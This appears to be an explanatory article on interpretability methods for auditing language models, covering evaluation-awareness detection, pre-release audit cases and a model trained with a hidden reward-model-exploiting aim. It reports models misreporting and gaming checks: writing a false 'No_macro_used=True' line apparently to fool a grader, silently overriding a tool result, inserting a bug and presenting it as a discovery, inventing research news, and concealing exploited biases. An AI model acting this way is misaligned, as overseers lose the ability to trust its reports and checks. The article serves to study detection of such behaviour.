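Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing ground truth by training Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents. The documents describe a series of models that write the symbol "§" in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught Qwen to use the symbol without discussing it or the evaluation in its reasoning. The researchers then used the symbol to label whether the model believed it was being evaluated in each response.

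Donnelly and colleagues tested ten linear probes, 22 readouts from the J-lens, and activation oracles on activations from before the symbol appeared. They built all of these on the original model, so none could simply have learned what the symbol means. None predicted the symbol reliably, and the methods didn't consistently do better than chance. The researchers consider this an easy case because their model relies on conspicuous clues.

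But the labels are imperfect. When the system prompt told the model that it belonged to the invented series, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to the exam questions in MMLU but only 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The original model had stated that it was being evaluated in 14% of HarmBench cases and no MMLU cases, though it often noted that MMLU questions looked like test questions. The symbol may therefore mostly indicate an exam format rather than a suspicion that someone is checking the model's behaviour. The experiment also didn't include NLAs. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a detector will work on a new model just because its average readings move in the expected direction.

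### What audits before release have found

Developers publish a system card with a new model, describing its capabilities and safety test results. According to Donnelly and colleagues, recent cards from Anthropic and OpenAI typically report only how often a model's output states that it is being tested. Anthropic has also used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and plans to include NLA checks for unspoken awareness in later audits.

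In a training case from the Mythos Preview system card, the task prohibited macros, which are reusable shortcuts in code. The model used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The NLA explanations referred to a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it, although the model wrote nothing about a grader or misleading one. The line is visibly false from the script alone, but the NLA's claim about its purpose is much harder to confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested grader awareness with an intervention in the odd-number experiment described earlier, but they used Opus 4.6 and an artificial task. That result makes their reading of Mythos Preview more plausible but does not confirm it.

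The researchers had better evidence for a case in which Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's result. The model had to use a program to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, but they had rigged the program to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which traces how features affect one another and the output, supported this. A feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the problem, and the model later attended more strongly to this earlier result than to the tool's.

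The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive anyone. *Verbalizable Representations* reports a similar case, in which the J-lens showed "hiding" before the tool had returned its wrong result. The researchers attribute the word to the system prompt, which had described tool calls as private. An alarming word in a readout can therefore come from the instructions rather than from the model's intentions.

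In other audits, the J-lens readings fit what the model did next. Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared at the comma where it changed course, and "fake" appeared on the verb "add" before its text mentioned any deception. In the Opus 4.5 system card, an auditor gave the model invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored them in its reply and made up different research news. The J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model identified the results as planted text rather than overlooked them. These are single transcripts, picked because they were interesting, so they don't show how often such readings mislead.

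#### English questions, Russian answers

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, and the audit also led the researchers to a cause they could check outside the model. In the Russian case mentioned earlier, a distressed user had mentioned vodka. The NLA explanations referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

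They then counted how often the NLA explanations mentioned each language for five transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each case, the explanations mentioned the reply's language long before the reply began, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. This made it unlikely that the NLA was naming languages at random.

Because the readings appeared so early and without good clues, the researchers suspected faulty training data. If someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in their original languages, training would have rewarded the model for guessing a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples. This is good evidence for their explanation because the search didn't depend on the NLA, though retraining the model without those examples would test more directly whether they caused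 the behaviour.

### Auditing a model with a hidden aim

Marks and colleagues created a harder test for auditors, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim. They trained it on invented documents about a paper from the University of Oxford that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

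Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this model to an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent could talk to the model and use various combinations of tools. It won only if it both found the model's odd habits and established that the model knew these habits exploited documented biases of reward models.

| Training data the agent could search | Without NLAs | With NLAs |
|---|---|---|
| None | under 3% wins | 12–15% wins |
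| The documents used in the first stage | search alone did well | no benefit |
| Data from all stages | fewer wins than with the first stage alone | better than without NLAs |

In a typical success without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read NLA explanations that described it as an example of known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agent under any condition. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting the habits.

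When the agent could search only the documents from the first stage, it often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately. It was less successful when it could search all the data, apparently because it expected the problem to come from the later stages and spent its time searching there. An auditor with the right training data may therefore have little need to decode activations. But real misalignment might not come from any one set of documents that a search could find.

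With a win rate of 12–15%, most audits still failed. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found, and explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. The researchers had trained the NLA on general text, but its two models started as copies of the audited model, so their weights already contained what that model had learned from the invented documents. Some of the explanations may have come from the verbalizer's weights instead of the activation being read. They would still help an auditor find the hidden aim, but they would be weaker evidence that the aim was present in that activation.

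The J-lens, which has no such memory, gave a similar result. At the start of the model's replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a version of the model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens showed neither word for the model that had it. The researchers already knew which words to look for, but an auditor who didn't would have to notice them among more ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat".

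Words that suggest an aim may also reflect what a model has read. The same researchers used the J-lens on a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks. When they forced its reply to an ordinary coding request to begin with "I", the readings included "fake", "secretly" and "trick". These words were already common after the model had trained only on documents describing ways to cheat, before reinforcement learning rewarded it for cheating. Reinforcement learning then made the words more frequent, and safety training made them less so. At the earliest stage, the readings may therefore reflect an association between the model's coding work and cheating rather than an intention to cheat.
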